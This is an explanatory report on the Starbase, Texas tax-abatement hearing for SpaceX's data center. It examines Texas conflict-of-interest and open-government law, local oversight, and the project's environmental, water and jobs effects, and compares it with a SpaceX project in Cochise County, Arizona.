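On the morning of the county's vote, The Texas Tribune published a study of local tax breaks for data centers, *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026). It found 53 agreements covering 34 data centers. The companies had guaranteed a total of 465 jobs, and about half of the agreements had no job terms.

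That works out to more than $2 million in lost tax for each guaranteed job. The real cost per job is lower, because data centers also employ more people than they guarantee, but a local government can enforce only what is in the agreement. If SpaceX contractually guaranteed its projected 500 jobs, that would be more than all 34 data centers combined guaranteed. In the example above, full abatements from the city and county would cost $605 million over ten years before subtracting any PILOTs, or about $1.2 million per job.

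KRGV's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026), a reprint of the study, reports that companies often negotiated these deals in private and through shell companies. The notice law does little to prevent this because the named applicant can be a shell company. SpaceX applied in its own name, and its plans for Starbase were public a month before the hearing, so residents of this company town have had more warning than people in some ordinary cities.

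Senate Bill 36, filed for the Texas legislative session that opens in January 2027, would ban such abatements, and Texas Democrats are considering ending corporate subsidies more broadly, according to The Texas Tribune's *Economy* page. Even if the bill fails, Chapter 312 will expire on September 1, 2029, unless lawmakers renew it.

A ban probably could not undo an agreement that Starbase signs in December, because the Texas Constitution forbids laws that impair existing contracts. It could still prevent new abatements for later phases. It would also put a deadline on any new application to the county. A bill passed in the regular session takes effect no earlier than late August 2027, unless two thirds of each chamber vote for it to take effect immediately.

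## Who checks a city run by the applicant's employees

The tax abatement needs two votes, and two of the three people who can vote on December 9, Mayor Bobby Peden and Commissioner Jordan Buss, work for SpaceX. Texas's conflict-of-interest law would normally keep a company's employee out of such a decision, but it probably won't keep these two out, because it makes an exception when most members of a governing body have the same conflict.

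### The conflict-of-interest test

The rules are in Chapter 171, the Texas Local Government Code's *Regulation of Conflicts of Interest of Officers of Municipalities*. They apply to city and county commissioners, school trustees and other local officials whose role is more than advisory. An official has a "substantial interest" in a business if at least one of these is true:

- The official owns 10 percent or more of its voting stock or shares.
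- The official owns 10 percent or more, or $15,000 or more, of its fair market value.
- The business supplied more than 10 percent of the official's gross income in the previous year.

The interest of a close relative, such as a spouse, parent or child, counts as the official's own.

Peden and Buss almost certainly meet the income test, since both hold senior jobs at SpaceX. Either could also meet the ownership test, since SpaceX pays many employees partly in stock and $15,000 is a small holding for an executive.

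An official with a substantial interest in a business must file an affidavit describing that interest before the vote. The official must also stay out of the matter if the decision would affect the business differently from the public, as a tax break for SpaceX clearly would. Knowingly breaking these rules is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail.

The Texas Attorney General has advised that Chapter 171 lets a local government contract with a business in which a member has a substantial interest, provided that the member follows the rules on affidavits and abstention. Chapter 171 replaced stricter Texas case law that could void such a contract outright. Cities can still adopt tougher rules. Starbase could require SpaceX employees to abstain from votes on SpaceX, though there is no sign that it has.

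### Why both SpaceX employees can vote

Under Section 171.004(c), an official who files an affidavit does not have to abstain if a majority of the members must also file, and do file, affidavits about similar interests in the same decision. Peden and Buss make up a majority of the three members, so if both file, both can vote.

Because Buss and the mayor both work for SpaceX, neither has to abstain. If Buss were the only SpaceX employee on the commission, he would have to leave the decision to the other two members. The same test applies to county officials, as the Texas Association of Counties' *Substantial interest in a business entity* (2025) explains. In Cameron County, three of the five commissioners court members would need similar interests before any of them could use the exception.

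An opponent could argue that the member who wants to vote does not count toward the majority, because the law refers to people "likewise required to file." All three Starbase commissioners would then need a conflict for the exception to apply. The more natural reading counts every member of the body, including the one relying on the exception.

The exception has a sensible purpose. If both SpaceX employees had to abstain, only Lois Wallace could vote, and one vote cannot approve an abatement. The city could not appoint temporary replacements, because a member who abstains still holds the seat. Any abatement for SpaceX, including this one, would fail regardless of its merits.

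| What Peden and Buss do | Who can lawfully vote | Whether the abatement can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both file and vote | All three members | Yes, even if Wallace votes no |
| Both file, but one chooses to abstain | The other and Wallace | Only if both vote yes |
| Both abstain | Wallace | No |
| Only one files | Wallace | No, because the exception needs two affidavits |

State law doesn't require either of the two to abstain. If one did so voluntarily, the city could still decide, but only with Wallace's agreement. An abstention would be the simplest way for the commission to answer the complaint that SpaceX is approving its own tax break.

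It is unclear whether Peden and Buss have filed their affidavits, but they have until the vote. A court can undo a decision over a Chapter 171 violation only if the measure would have failed without the offending vote. If either of them does not file, neither would qualify for the exception, and the abatement would fail without their two votes. Filing both short affidavits would avoid this risk, so a Chapter 171 lawsuit is unlikely to succeed unless someone makes a careless mistake.

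### The ban on tax breaks for officials' own property

Under a separate conflict rule in Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code, the *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act*, a city generally cannot grant a new tax abatement for property that a member of its governing body, or of its planning or zoning board, owns or leases. The rule doesn't mention property that belongs to a member's employer. SpaceX would own the data center, and a company's property does not legally belong to its employees or shareholders.

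A 2008 attorney general's opinion supports this narrow reading. Sterling County had asked about a wind company that wanted an abatement for turbines on the land of a county commissioner, who would receive royalties from the company. Ezel's *TX AG Opinion GA-0600* reproduces the reply, in which Greg Abbott, then attorney general, concluded that the equivalent rule for counties would not bar the abatement merely because the commissioner owned the land. For other reasons, he doubted that the turbines qualified. If owning the land under a project doesn't trigger the ban, working for the project's owner is very unlikely to. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but they usually give such opinions some weight.

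The ban therefore covers small conflicts of interest but not this much larger one. If Peden owned a shop on the site, the city could not give the shop a new abatement, but he can vote on one for his employer's $24 billion project.

### The third commissioner and the voting record

Wallace does not work for SpaceX, but Peden and Buss, the two members who do, appointed her after Jenna Petrzelka resigned. When a commissioner in a Type C city resigns, the remaining members appoint the replacement under the Texas Local Government Code's *Commission Form of Government in General-Law Municipality*.

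Her biography on the City of Starbase website says she has "excitedly followed the company's development" since growing up near its site in McGregor. It mentions a husband but not his employer. If he works for SpaceX, Chapter 171 would treat his interest as hers, and all three commissioners would need to file affidavits. None of this shows how she will vote.

The commission's early votes on SpaceX matters were unanimous. The Texas Tribune reported that all three members approved the interest-free loan from SpaceX and a series of other measures in May 2025, and they voted together again on zoning in June. Petrzelka's husband reportedly worked for SpaceX too, so the whole first commission probably had a substantial interest in the company.

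Wallace's votes are harder to trace. The City of Starbase's *City Commission Meetings* page links to agendas and document packets but doesn't show how each member voted. News coverage of the city's 2026 decisions doesn't give her votes either, and no report mentions her dissenting on a SpaceX matter.

She may have a veto over changes to the city's guidelines, which every abatement has to follow. The guidelines last two years, and changing them sooner takes three fourths of the members, which in Starbase means all three. If they limit abatements to less than 100 percent, Peden and Buss cannot lift the limit early without her. But an ordinary majority can adopt the first set, so the two of them could have made the guidelines generous from the start.

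### Open meetings

The Texas Open Meetings Act requires a governing body to discuss and decide public business in meetings it announced in advance. Any two members of a three-member commission make a quorum, the number needed to hold a meeting, so Peden and Buss cannot lawfully discuss the tax break with each other in private, even at work.

That rule is strict for two managers at the same company, and it is very hard to enforce because a private conversation leaves no record. A work discussion about the data center could easily turn into one about the city's decision.

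Starbase's record on public notice is reasonably good. The city posted an agenda and packet for each of the nine meetings it held from late May to late September 2025. The first four meetings, including the one on zoning, started at 9 a.m. on weekdays, when many people are at work. From July, the commission met at 7 p.m.

An abatement takes effect only if the commission approves it at a "regularly scheduled meeting," and the December 9, 2026 hearing may not be one. In the second half of 2025, Starbase scheduled its regular meetings for the third Wednesday of the month, but December 9 is the second Wednesday. The commission may have changed its calendar since then. If the hearing is at a special meeting, approval that night might not be valid, and the commission would need to vote again at a regular one.

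State law also lets officials discuss incentives for a company in closed session, as Cameron County did before its vote in November. They must still vote in public. Residents could attend the whole hearing on December 9 without hearing the commissioners discuss the most important financial terms.

### Public records

Under the Texas Public Information Act, anyone can request a city's records. If the city wants to withhold them, it usually has to ask the attorney general for a ruling, and it can sue the attorney general if it loses.

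By late December 2025, seven months after it became a city, Starbase had filed at least four lawsuits against Attorney General Ken Paxton over rulings that it must release records, according to Hoodline's *Musk’s Company Town Slaps Paxton With Another Austin Records Suit* (2025). Three of the lawsuits followed requests for emails and invoices by Dave Hendricks, a reporter at the television station KVEO. Que Onda Magazine's *Starbase sues Texas AG Paxton over public records rulings* reported that journalists had asked for records of the city's operations and its ties to SpaceX.

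In one case, SpaceX's lawyers argued that releasing certain emails would reveal technical details about critical infrastructure, according to KURV. Some of the city's records may well contain sensitive information about rockets, and companies elsewhere can also object to the release of their information. But a city normally has its own interests to weigh against a company's request for secrecy, while in Starbase the officials who decide whether to sue mostly work for the company.

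The attorney general has ruled against the city several times, so this check has some force, but it is slow. A lawsuit can delay the release of records until long after the decision they concern. The Texas Supreme Court held in a 2015 case, cited in SOS Alliance's *Plaintiffs Original Petition* (2026), that requesters can sue for records without waiting for the attorney general to rule, but few residents would pay for a lawsuit to obtain emails. Tom Leatherbury, a media law specialist at Southern Methodist University, told reporters in an article carried by Talking Points Memo that the attorney general's office also can't investigate whether records contain the trade secrets a company claims.

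Under Chapter 312, information the company gives the city about the equipment and activities planned for the site also stays confidential until the parties sign an abatement. Residents may therefore be unable to see what would be exempted until the city has agreed to the exemption.

They might learn some of the terms from the county. At least seven days before signing an abatement, a city must send the proposed agreement to the other local governments that tax the property. If Starbase plans to sign on December 9, Cameron County should have received a copy by December 2. Anyone could ask the county for it, although the confidential parts would stay secret and the county might answer too late for the hearing. The agreement would still be valid if Starbase failed to send the copy.

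### City elections

Residents can't vote on the abatement, and their next regular chance to replace the commission is in May 2028. Commissioners serve two-year terms, and the city canceled the uncontested May 2026 election, as KSST Radio's *No Run-Off Election Needed for City of Starbase* (2026) reported. Texas cities without their own charters have no recall elections, so voters can't remove a commissioner early.

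CBS News reported 283 eligible voters in May 2025, and 218 people voted on incorporation. At that turnout, a challenger could win a seat in a two-person race with 110 votes. But running against a SpaceX vice president could be uncomfortable for someone who depends on the company for a salary or a home.

If a non-employee won one of the two SpaceX employees' seats, the majority exception would no longer apply, assuming that Wallace has no substantial interest herself. The remaining employee would then have to abstain from decisions on the company's tax breaks, leaving the other two members to decide.

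A valid abatement would still bind a new commission, but the new members could enforce its terms. The agreement must allow city employees to inspect the site, and SpaceX would have to certify each year that it was complying. If the company broke the terms, the city could cancel or change the agreement. Until voters replace them, the same two SpaceX employees will help decide whether the company has complied.

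State law also requires each commissioner to post a $3,000 bond to guarantee faithful service, but that amount is trivial compared with a tax break that could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Going to court

A resident cannot sue just because they think the abatement is a bad deal. A plaintiff needs standing, which usually requires an injury of their own that differs from the harm to the general public. Someone in Brownsville who objects to SpaceX's influence would probably not have standing.

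Texas courts make an exception for local taxpayers, who can sue to stop an illegal use of public money before it happens. This exception generally covers people who pay property tax, not those who pay only sales tax. Many Starbase residents live in homes that SpaceX owns, so they may not qualify. The people most likely to qualify are those outside the company who own land in the city, including the owners whose land Starbase annexed in September.

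Even they could struggle to challenge the abatement, because a court might not treat a tax exemption as spending. The Chapter 380 agreement is easier to challenge if it includes grants. The Texas Constitution restricts gifts of public money to private companies, and courts look for a public purpose, a return for the public and enough control to make sure the public receives it. A large grant to SpaceX with no enforceable promises in return would be much easier to challenge than one tied to jobs or roads.

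The Open Meetings Act lets more people go to court. Any interested person, including a journalist, can sue over a violation, and a judge can void the officials' decision. If messages showed that Peden and Buss had settled the matter privately, a plaintiff would have a better case under this act than under the conflict-of-interest law.

### The attorney general and the Legislature

The attorney general can issue an opinion on how Chapter 171 applies, but only certain officials, such as a county attorney or the chair of a legislative committee, can request one. Opinions often take months and don't resolve disputed facts. In the Sterling County case, Abbott thought the commissioner probably had a conflict but left the commissioner to decide whether to abstain. Local prosecutors would normally decide whether to bring criminal charges under Chapter 171, but they would have no grounds to do so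 if both SpaceX employees filed their affidavits.

The Legislature could close the gap by removing the majority exception for tax breaks, or by requiring requests to go to the county when most of a city's governing body works for the applicant. None of the data center bills that Hiar and Webb described in November would do either.

One of them, House Bill 374, would restrict counties' ability to sign nondisclosure agreements with data centers. In these agreements, officials promise to keep a company's plans secret during negotiations. As reported, the bill covers counties, so it would not restrict Starbase's commission. It would probably have changed little in Cameron County either, because SpaceX applied there openly. The bill also wouldn't affect any duty of confidentiality that Peden and Buss owe SpaceX as employees, and such a duty could give them a stronger reason to stay silent than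 an agreement between the company and a city.

Lawmakers have not consistently restrained the city. In 2025 SpaceX supported a bill to move control over beach closures for launches from the county to Starbase. County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr. wrote to lawmakers that the bill "does not serve the public interest," and a House panel rejected it, Fortune reported. By that September, however, the city could authorize closures except when a state board prohibited them. The Texas Space Commission's *TSC BoD Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an order that bars Starbase from closing the beach for space flight activities on certain dates, including part of the Labor Day weekend.

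### The county and state agencies

Cameron County has been the most effective check so far. Its commissioners answer to voters across the county, and three of them were willing to refuse the tax break. But their decision doesn't bind Starbase and, as Marigny noted, it did not prohibit the project.

State agencies are also independent of the company, but they don't necessarily oppose its plans. TCEQ approved the turbines. *Parks commissioners to consider sale of Boca Chica Park to SpaceX* (Garcia, 2026) reports that the state's parks commissioners are now considering whether to sell SpaceX about 1,300 acres near the launch site, despite Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa's request to hold off.

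The city joined the public argument over that sale, although the deal was between SpaceX and the state. Garcia (2026), in *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential land deal*, reported that the city tried to calm fears of a private takeover by saying that the purchase did not include the beach. A city might reasonably correct a rumor about its own beach, but Starbase was also defending a purchase by its mayor's employer.

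### Self-government or self-dealing

Critics object that SpaceX is in effect judging its own request. Peden and Buss owe the city a fair decision on how much tax SpaceX should pay, but their careers depend on the company, which wants to pay less. They may believe the tax break is good for Starbase, and they may be right, but nobody outside SpaceX's workforce has to agree before the city grants it.

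Defenders can reply that residents knew who the candidates worked for and voted 212 to 6 to create the city anyway. Towns with one dominant employer are common, and disqualifying every employee could leave some of them unable to govern. The majority exception was in state law decades before Starbase existed. The Legislature has written a similar exception for the board of a special district, published in Public.Law's *Tex. Spec. Dist. Local Laws Code Section 3869.058*. Leonardo Olivares, the former city manager, saw nothing illegal in SpaceX's loan to the city and called Starbase "a very tightly run organization and community."

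The defense is strongest where the people who chose the government also live with the effects of its decisions. SpaceX employees can reasonably decide to live in a city that taxes their employer lightly, particularly when the company pays most of the city's taxes. The defense is weaker for people who own land in Starbase but live elsewhere, since they cannot vote there. It is also weak for anyone living on the land the city annexed in September. About seven eighths of Starbase's present area was outside the city when residents voted to create it, and the people there have not yet had a chance to vote in a city election.

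## What the project means for residents inside and outside the city

Most of the people who would live with the power plant's exhaust and truck traffic cannot vote in Starbase, the city that governs it. The site was part of Brownsville until August, and central Brownsville is about 9 miles to its west. Starbase's voters live farther away, in the city's original homes near the launch pad, about 12 miles east of the site in a straight line.

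### People who live in Starbase

In early 2025 Starbase had around 500 residents. About 260 worked for SpaceX and most of the others were relatives of employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk's Space City in Texas Sparks Uproar as Residents Face Eviction Threats*. The uproar in that headline was over the city's zoning notice, whose wording state law dictates. Planning Magazine later put the population at 600 and reported that only a handful of people remained from before SpaceX arrived. Neither figure covers the land that the city annexed in September 2026.

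SpaceX and its employees have been buying houses in the area since 2014. *Brownsville lands $3.2B AI drone tech company* (Garcia, 2026) describes the once quiet village as a high-end gated community where most residents are SpaceX employees. The company is also a landlord. Its advertisement for a housing manager, posted on the recruitment site Space Talent, requires the manager to collect rent and reject any change a resident makes to the lease form unless a vice president approves it.

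The lease form does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a tenancy ends when the job does. Texas law leaves that mainly to the lease. If the lease makes employment a condition, a tenant who resigns or is dismissed could lose the house soon afterwards. Under an ordinary lease, the tenant could stay until the end of the term by paying the rent. To evict a tenant, a landlord has to give notice and then sue in a justice court, which belongs to the county, not Starbase.

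A tenant who moves out of Starbase also loses the right to vote there. There are no reports that SpaceX has used a lease to punish anyone for their politics. But the city had only 283 eligible voters in May 2025, and SpaceX largely determines who they are through its ordinary decisions about hiring and housing.

Residents with no tie to SpaceX had trouble getting water in the city's first summer. In July 2025 Cameron County stopped delivering water to homes in and around Starbase, ending a service that had run for decades and cost $15 a month. Keith Reynolds, a resident who doesn't work for SpaceX, said the county "decided to leave everybody high and dry," according to Montoya (2025), a local blogger who quoted the San Antonio Express-News.

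Kent Myers, then the city administrator, sided with the residents. He wrote to County Commissioner Sofia Benavides that the sudden cut-off "poses safety and public health risks" (Zimmerman, *Local county abruptly stops delivering water to Boca Chica*). He also wrote that Starbase had neither the legal authority nor the capacity to deliver the water itself.

SpaceX offered these households access to its water system on strict terms. They would have to make a permanent commitment to leave the area whenever SpaceX needed it empty for launches, tests or other operations. The company would not guarantee the amount or quality of the water, and residents would give up their right to sue, according to bdtechtube's *SpaceX is building a water pipeline to Starbase* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article. The city had spoken up for residents outside the company, but they depended on SpaceX for a utility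 that most cities provide.

Some landowners in the annexed area doubt that the city will look after them. Barbara Buckner, whose grandmother bought property there, asked, "How can you be supporting residents when you work for SpaceX?" Gerold Podraza, 83, said people with money were using their influence over politicians. Both spoke against the annexation in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas* (2026), an NPR report. Myers had told Planning Magazine that people often failed to see that the city and the company were separate.

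### Neighbors without a vote

Brownsville has nearly 200,000 people and Cameron County more than 420,000. Any of them may speak at the December 9 hearing, but only Starbase residents can vote the commissioners out. Those who live elsewhere have more influence over the county, the state and, in some cases, the courts.

Every voter in the county helps elect the county judge and one of the four commissioners. Benavides represents the precinct that includes Starbase. In August she told NPR that the law allowed the city to annex more land and "there's nothing that we can do to stop it." The county did have a say over SpaceX's tax break, which it refused in November. Only Eddie Treviño Jr. and Joey Lopez voted to continue, so Benavides must have been one of the three who refused.

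Environmental advocates had protested outside the county courthouse a week earlier, according to KRGV's *Advocates urge Cameron County leaders to reject $24B SpaceX data center* (2026). The protest may have influenced the commissioners, but they deliberated in private.

Neighbors received no notice of the state turbine permit. They can complain to TCEQ about smoke, dust or smells, but the agency doesn't regulate noise. They would get public notice and a chance to comment if TCEQ decided that the turbines and the fuel cells were one project, because the stricter federal permit requires both. That decision matters more to people who live near the site than the tax hearing does.

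Neighbors can also sue. Texas law lets property owners claim damages for a nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with the use of their land, and the state's Supreme Court accepted in 2016 that noise from a gas compressor station could qualify. Eighty plaintiffs are already suing SpaceX for gross negligence and trespass over loud blasts from 11 rocket tests, according to The Texas Tribune's *Environment* page. Such lawsuits are slow and usually begin after the damage has occurred, so they are a poor way to influence a plant that SpaceX is still building.

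### Air, noise and traffic

Most of the figures for the project's effects are projections by SpaceX or its consultants. The table separates them from counts and measurements.

| Effect | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | Up to 248.86 tons a year from the temporary turbines | SpaceX proposed this limit and TCEQ adopted it |
| Noise at nearby homes | None published | |
| Traffic from the project | None published | |
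| Water for the data center | None published | |
| Water for SpaceX's current operations | 2 million gallons a day | SpaceX's own figure |
| Construction jobs | 3,000 so far, 5,550 in total | SpaceX's count and its projection |
| Permanent jobs | 500 | SpaceX's projection |
| Average weekly wage in the Brownsville area | Up about 53 percent | Measured, but SpaceX's share of the rise is uncertain |

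Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and worsen asthma. The permit limits total yearly emissions, but nobody can work out from that limit how much pollution would reach a particular house. Estimating that would take a computer model of the wind and the exhaust stacks, which the stricter federal permit would have required.

The wind near Brownsville usually blows from the southeast, so most of the exhaust should travel inland and pass north of the city center. Winter cold fronts bring north winds, which would carry the exhaust toward Mexico. The site is close to the ship channel, where other companies are building terminals to export liquefied natural gas, so residents will breathe pollution from both the power plant and the terminals.

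Opponents also point to SpaceX's environmental record. In 2024 the EPA found that the company had violated the Clean Water Act by discharging tens of thousands of gallons of industrial wastewater at its launch site, NPR reported. The violation is weak evidence about the turbines' emissions, but it gives more support to the complaint that regulators have sometimes intervened only after SpaceX has acted.

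Noise should affect far fewer people than air pollution. Thirty-five equally loud machines running together are about 15 decibels louder than one, and sound from a single point drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. People in central Brownsville are very unlikely to hear the plant. Anyone living within a mile or two could hear it day and night, depending on the silencers and walls SpaceX installs. Brownsville's proposed one-mile buffer around homes would not cover the project site.

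The data center site is beside State Highway 4, the only road to Starbase. Bekah Hinojosa, the South Texas Environmental Justice Network co-founder who spoke at Brownsville's August meeting, described the road to NPR as "always under construction." NPR's reporter saw large trucks passing on the way to the beach.

Thousands of construction workers would add to this traffic. The site is near the Brownsville end of the highway, so workers coming from Brownsville would not use the last dozen miles to the coast, but everyone driving from Brownsville to the beach would have to pass the site. The state plans to spend $192.4 million widening the road between Brownsville and Starbase, starting in fiscal year 2027, according to The Texas Tribune. The widening should eventually ease traffic, but the roadwork could coincide with the busiest period of construction at the data center.

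### Water for the data center

Neither SpaceX nor Starbase has publicly said who would supply the site's water. SpaceX told Brownsville in August that Starbase could provide utilities sooner, but SpaceX vice president Sheila McCorkle said of Brownsville's public utility, "We are in line like everyone else." This suggests that SpaceX may want to buy water from Brownsville, though the August agreement doesn't promise the company any.

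SpaceX's existing operations already use 2 million gallons of water a day, equal to nearly a tenth of Brownsville's consumption. How much the data center would add depends on its cooling. SpaceX plans a closed loop, which can release its heat through either dry coolers or cooling towers. Dry coolers work like a car's radiator and use almost no water, while cooling towers evaporate a lot of it.

A rough calculation gives the upper end of the range. It assumes that the computers and their cooling use 406 megawatts on average, about what the turbines can supply under their emissions cap, and that all of this heat leaves by evaporation:

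- 406 megawatts for 24 hours is about 35 trillion joules of heat.
- Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules.
- The site would therefore evaporate about 14.6 million kilograms of water a day, or 3.9 million gallons.

This is almost twice as much water as SpaceX uses now and nearly a fifth of what Brownsville uses. Dry coolers would reduce it to almost zero. SpaceX has proposed dry cooling for its planned data center in Arizona, according to Giella, so it may do the same in Texas. A written commitment to dry cooling would address most of the opponents' concern about water.

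### Whether the $200 million pledge is binding

SpaceX now says it promised Brownsville $200 million for water and wastewater systems. The August agreement was for up to $220 million, so the newer figure is probably rounded.

The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a name people often use for documents they don't intend to enforce in court. The name doesn't determine whether the agreement is enforceable. A Texas court would ask whether the parties meant to be bound and whether the terms were definite enough. The terms in WaterTechOnline's *Brownsville approves $220 million water infrastructure agreement with SpaceX* are fairly definite, with fixed sums and conditions for payment. Brownsville has also done what it agreed to do by releasing the land. Enforceability still depends on the full text, because a clause stating that the document creates no legal obligations could defeat a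 claim.

Even a binding agreement would not guarantee the full amount. The first $40 million was due by about the end of September, and no report has confirmed that SpaceX paid it. The other $180 million comes due only when the desalination plant's expansion can move forward. KRGV reported in August that the expansion had not yet been designed, and it also needs permits. If it stalled, SpaceX might never owe the $180 million.

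The wastewater reuse project should be finished in 2030, but SpaceX has already started installing turbines, so the data center could be using water for several years before the new supply is ready. Still, if SpaceX pays in full and uses dry cooling, Brownsville would gain far more water than the data center consumes.

### Jobs and wages

SpaceX's record as an employer is the strongest part of its case. The Texas Tribune reported that the company's South Texas staff grew from 300 in 2020 to more than 3,400 in 2024.

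The evidence on how many of these jobs went to local people comes mainly from SpaceX:

- A company analysis estimated that 70 percent of a workforce of 4,000 was local, according to Planning Magazine.
- SpaceX says that local residents made up between 60 and 80 percent of new hires at its Texas sites other than TeraFab, its planned chip plant, according to ConstructConnect.
- Damian Barrera, a SpaceX tax manager, told the Starbase commission that nearly all of the 500 people hired in 2025 for GigaBay, a rocket factory, lived in Cameron County.

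These figures may count people who moved to the county for the job. An engineer who came from California and rents a house in Starbase is a county resident, so Barrera's number doesn't show that nearly all the jobs went to people who already lived in the county. At the 70 percent rate, local people would fill about 350 of the data center's 500 permanent jobs.

The data center would also create few permanent jobs for its cost. GigaBay, a $506 million project, is expected to create 500 jobs, or about $1 million of investment per job. The data center would create the same number for $24 billion, or $48 million per job. Construction would employ many more people, but only temporarily.

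The average weekly wage in the Brownsville area rose by about 53 percent, compared with 45 percent across Texas, and Garcia credits SpaceX with the increase. Most of it would probably have happened anyway. If local pay had only kept pace with the state, wages would now be about 5 percent lower. That difference is a real gain for a poor area, but SpaceX shares the credit for it with the LNG projects and other employers.

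Brownsville's poverty rate is still about 24 percent, and its median household income in 2024 was $52,130, compared with about $78,000 nationally. Supporters of large industrial projects begin their case with these figures. Treviño, who voted to keep the county's tax talks alive, has said he doesn't want local families "struggling any longer." Gilberto Salinas, who heads Brownsville's economic development corporation, recalled how scarce jobs were in the 1980s and said, "I refuse for my community to go back to those days."

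Jason Medina co-founded a school for pipefitters in the Rio Grande Valley and has trained people from a halfway house to work on projects like SpaceX's. Speaking about the region's new industries in general, before SpaceX announced the data center, he called the environmental criticism fair but said, "We need these jobs."

Opponents doubt that the benefits will reach the people who need them. Etienne Rosas, a researcher and former congressional candidate, compared Brownsville's relationship with large companies to "dating a narcissist," because he thinks the companies make promises and then put their own growth first. He would rather the city invest in social programs and in workers for schools, health care and renewable energy.

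The South Texas Environmental Justice Network objects to the loss of land and wildlife as well as to pollution. Its other co-founder, Christopher Basaldú, an anthropologist from Brownsville, told Scientific American that SpaceX had "already proven itself to be an extremely bad neighbor." He visited the beach partly to escape construction.

### Closures of the road and the beach

Many local people had judged SpaceX by its closures of Boca Chica Beach long before they heard of a data center. The company has to clear the beach and Highway 4 during launches and some tests. The data center would not need such closures, but they help explain why neighbors are reluctant to trust SpaceX.

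The county used to order beach closures and typically granted SpaceX's requests for them. In 2025 the Legislature gave the power to close the beach on weekdays to the Texas Space Commission, a state board. The board promptly issued a standing order that lets Starbase decide almost alone, Planning Magazine reported. The Texas Supreme Court was reviewing the arrangement that year.

The change may not have added many closures, because the county had rarely refused them. But it moved the decision from officials elected by all county voters to a commission chosen by a few hundred people. In September 2025 the county agreed to let Starbase manage part of the beach, including construction and special events there, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

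Federal regulators now allow up to 25 Starship launches a year, so beach closures could become more frequent. The Esto'k Gna, also known as the Carrizo/Comecrudo Tribal Nation, hold ceremonies at the beach on particular dates, and SpaceX's activities have already prevented some of these ceremonies. The state's land office describes access to Gulf beaches as a constitutional right.

### The talks over state parkland

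In the autumn of 2026, Texans learned that the state might also sell SpaceX part of Boca Chica State Park. On October 19, Governor Greg Abbott said that no sale would happen soon, according to *Boca Chica state park rumored to be for sale to SpaceX* (Garcia, 2026). Less than two weeks later, *Texans fear SpaceX will control Boca Chica* (Garcia and Martinez, 2026) reported that a draft agenda, which the state parks department had fought to keep secret, included a discussion of giving up control of 1,300 acres.

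SpaceX confirmed on November 13 that it was discussing a purchase of about 1,200 acres. It said the land included no part of the beach (Rains, 2026, *Is Boca Chica Beach for sale?*) and that it planned to preserve half of the property as coastal habitat. Later reports again gave the area as 1,300 acres.

Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa asked the state parks department in November to hold off on the proposed sale of Boca Chica State Park. The department put the sale back on the agenda on December 3, according to Garcia's *Texas parks officials revive proposed sale of Boca Chica State Park* (2026). The parks commissioners will discuss it behind closed doors on December 11, two days after Starbase's tax hearing. They have not scheduled a vote, but staff will ask for permission to start public notice and comment, according to Focal News' *Texas Parks Commission to Weigh SpaceX Bid for 1,300 Acres*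 (2026).

Neighbors would have a formal chance to comment on the park sale, which they did not have with the turbines. The South Texas Environmental Justice Network and other groups have also sued in federal court over a planned land exchange. SpaceX would receive over 700 acres of wildlife refuge in the exchange, Bekah Hinojosa told Democracy Now!

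## How comparable projects fared on ordinary city and county land

On the afternoon of December 9, the Planning and Zoning Commission of Cochise County, in southeastern Arizona, is due to vote on another SpaceX data center, Colossus 3, a $50 billion project on 747 acres near the town of Willcox. SpaceX is an outside applicant there, which makes the project the closest match for the one in Starbase. But the Cochise County commission will decide whether SpaceX may build, while Starbase's commission will decide on taxes and incentives.

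The Arizona project would also be much larger, drawing 6,000 megawatts from the public grid at full size, eight times the output of SpaceX's turbines at Starbase. Occhino (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* that this is nearly two thirds of the record demand on Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers.

### Cochise County's rules for data centers

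Texas counties have almost no zoning power, but Cochise County, Arizona, zones its rural land. It drafted rules for data centers months before SpaceX applied. Officials held work sessions in January and February 2026, and the planning commission endorsed the rules 9-0 in March. The elected Board of Supervisors took them up on April 7.

Under the rules in Cochise County's *Docket R26-01 Data Centers* (2026), a presentation for that meeting, every data center needs a special use authorization, which the county can refuse or grant with conditions. The applicant has to describe its cooling and backup power and show that it can get enough electricity without harming existing customers. It can routinely use drinking water for cooling only if it proves that reused water isn't feasible. If no fire department covers the site, the applicant must explain who would respond to a fire and how quickly.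 The county can also ask for studies of noise, traffic and drainage.

Most of the people who commented on the rules opposed data centers altogether, but nobody objected to regulating them.

Tombstone Resources, a SpaceX subsidiary, applied on October 30 without mentioning SpaceX. The commission will vote 40 days later. Starbase will hold its hearing 33 days after giving notice, so SpaceX will wait only slightly longer for a vote in an ordinary county than in its company town.

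### The conditions that planners proposed

In early December the county's planning manager, Matthew Taylor, recommended approval with 13 conditions, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions* (2026). SpaceX would get exceptions to three of the usual rules.

| Rule | Usual limit | Proposed for SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 30 feet | 40 feet for computer buildings, 80 feet for cooling equipment and water tanks |
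| Share of the site under buildings and equipment | A quarter | Half |
| Construction hours | 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., with no Sunday work | Around the clock, except for blasting and pile driving |

In return, SpaceX could not drill new wells for the data center anywhere in the Willcox groundwater basin or use groundwater for cooling. It would build in four stages and could not connect any of them to power until two local electric cooperatives confirmed they could supply the electricity. It would also need a fire plan before its first building permit and its own crew for electrical and battery fires before it switched on any batteries.

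SpaceX and the Board of Supervisors would also have to sign a contract on who pays for roads and emergency services before the first building permit is issued. The county says it wants a project that "pays for itself." Cameron County could have sought a similar contract only by offering a tax break in return.

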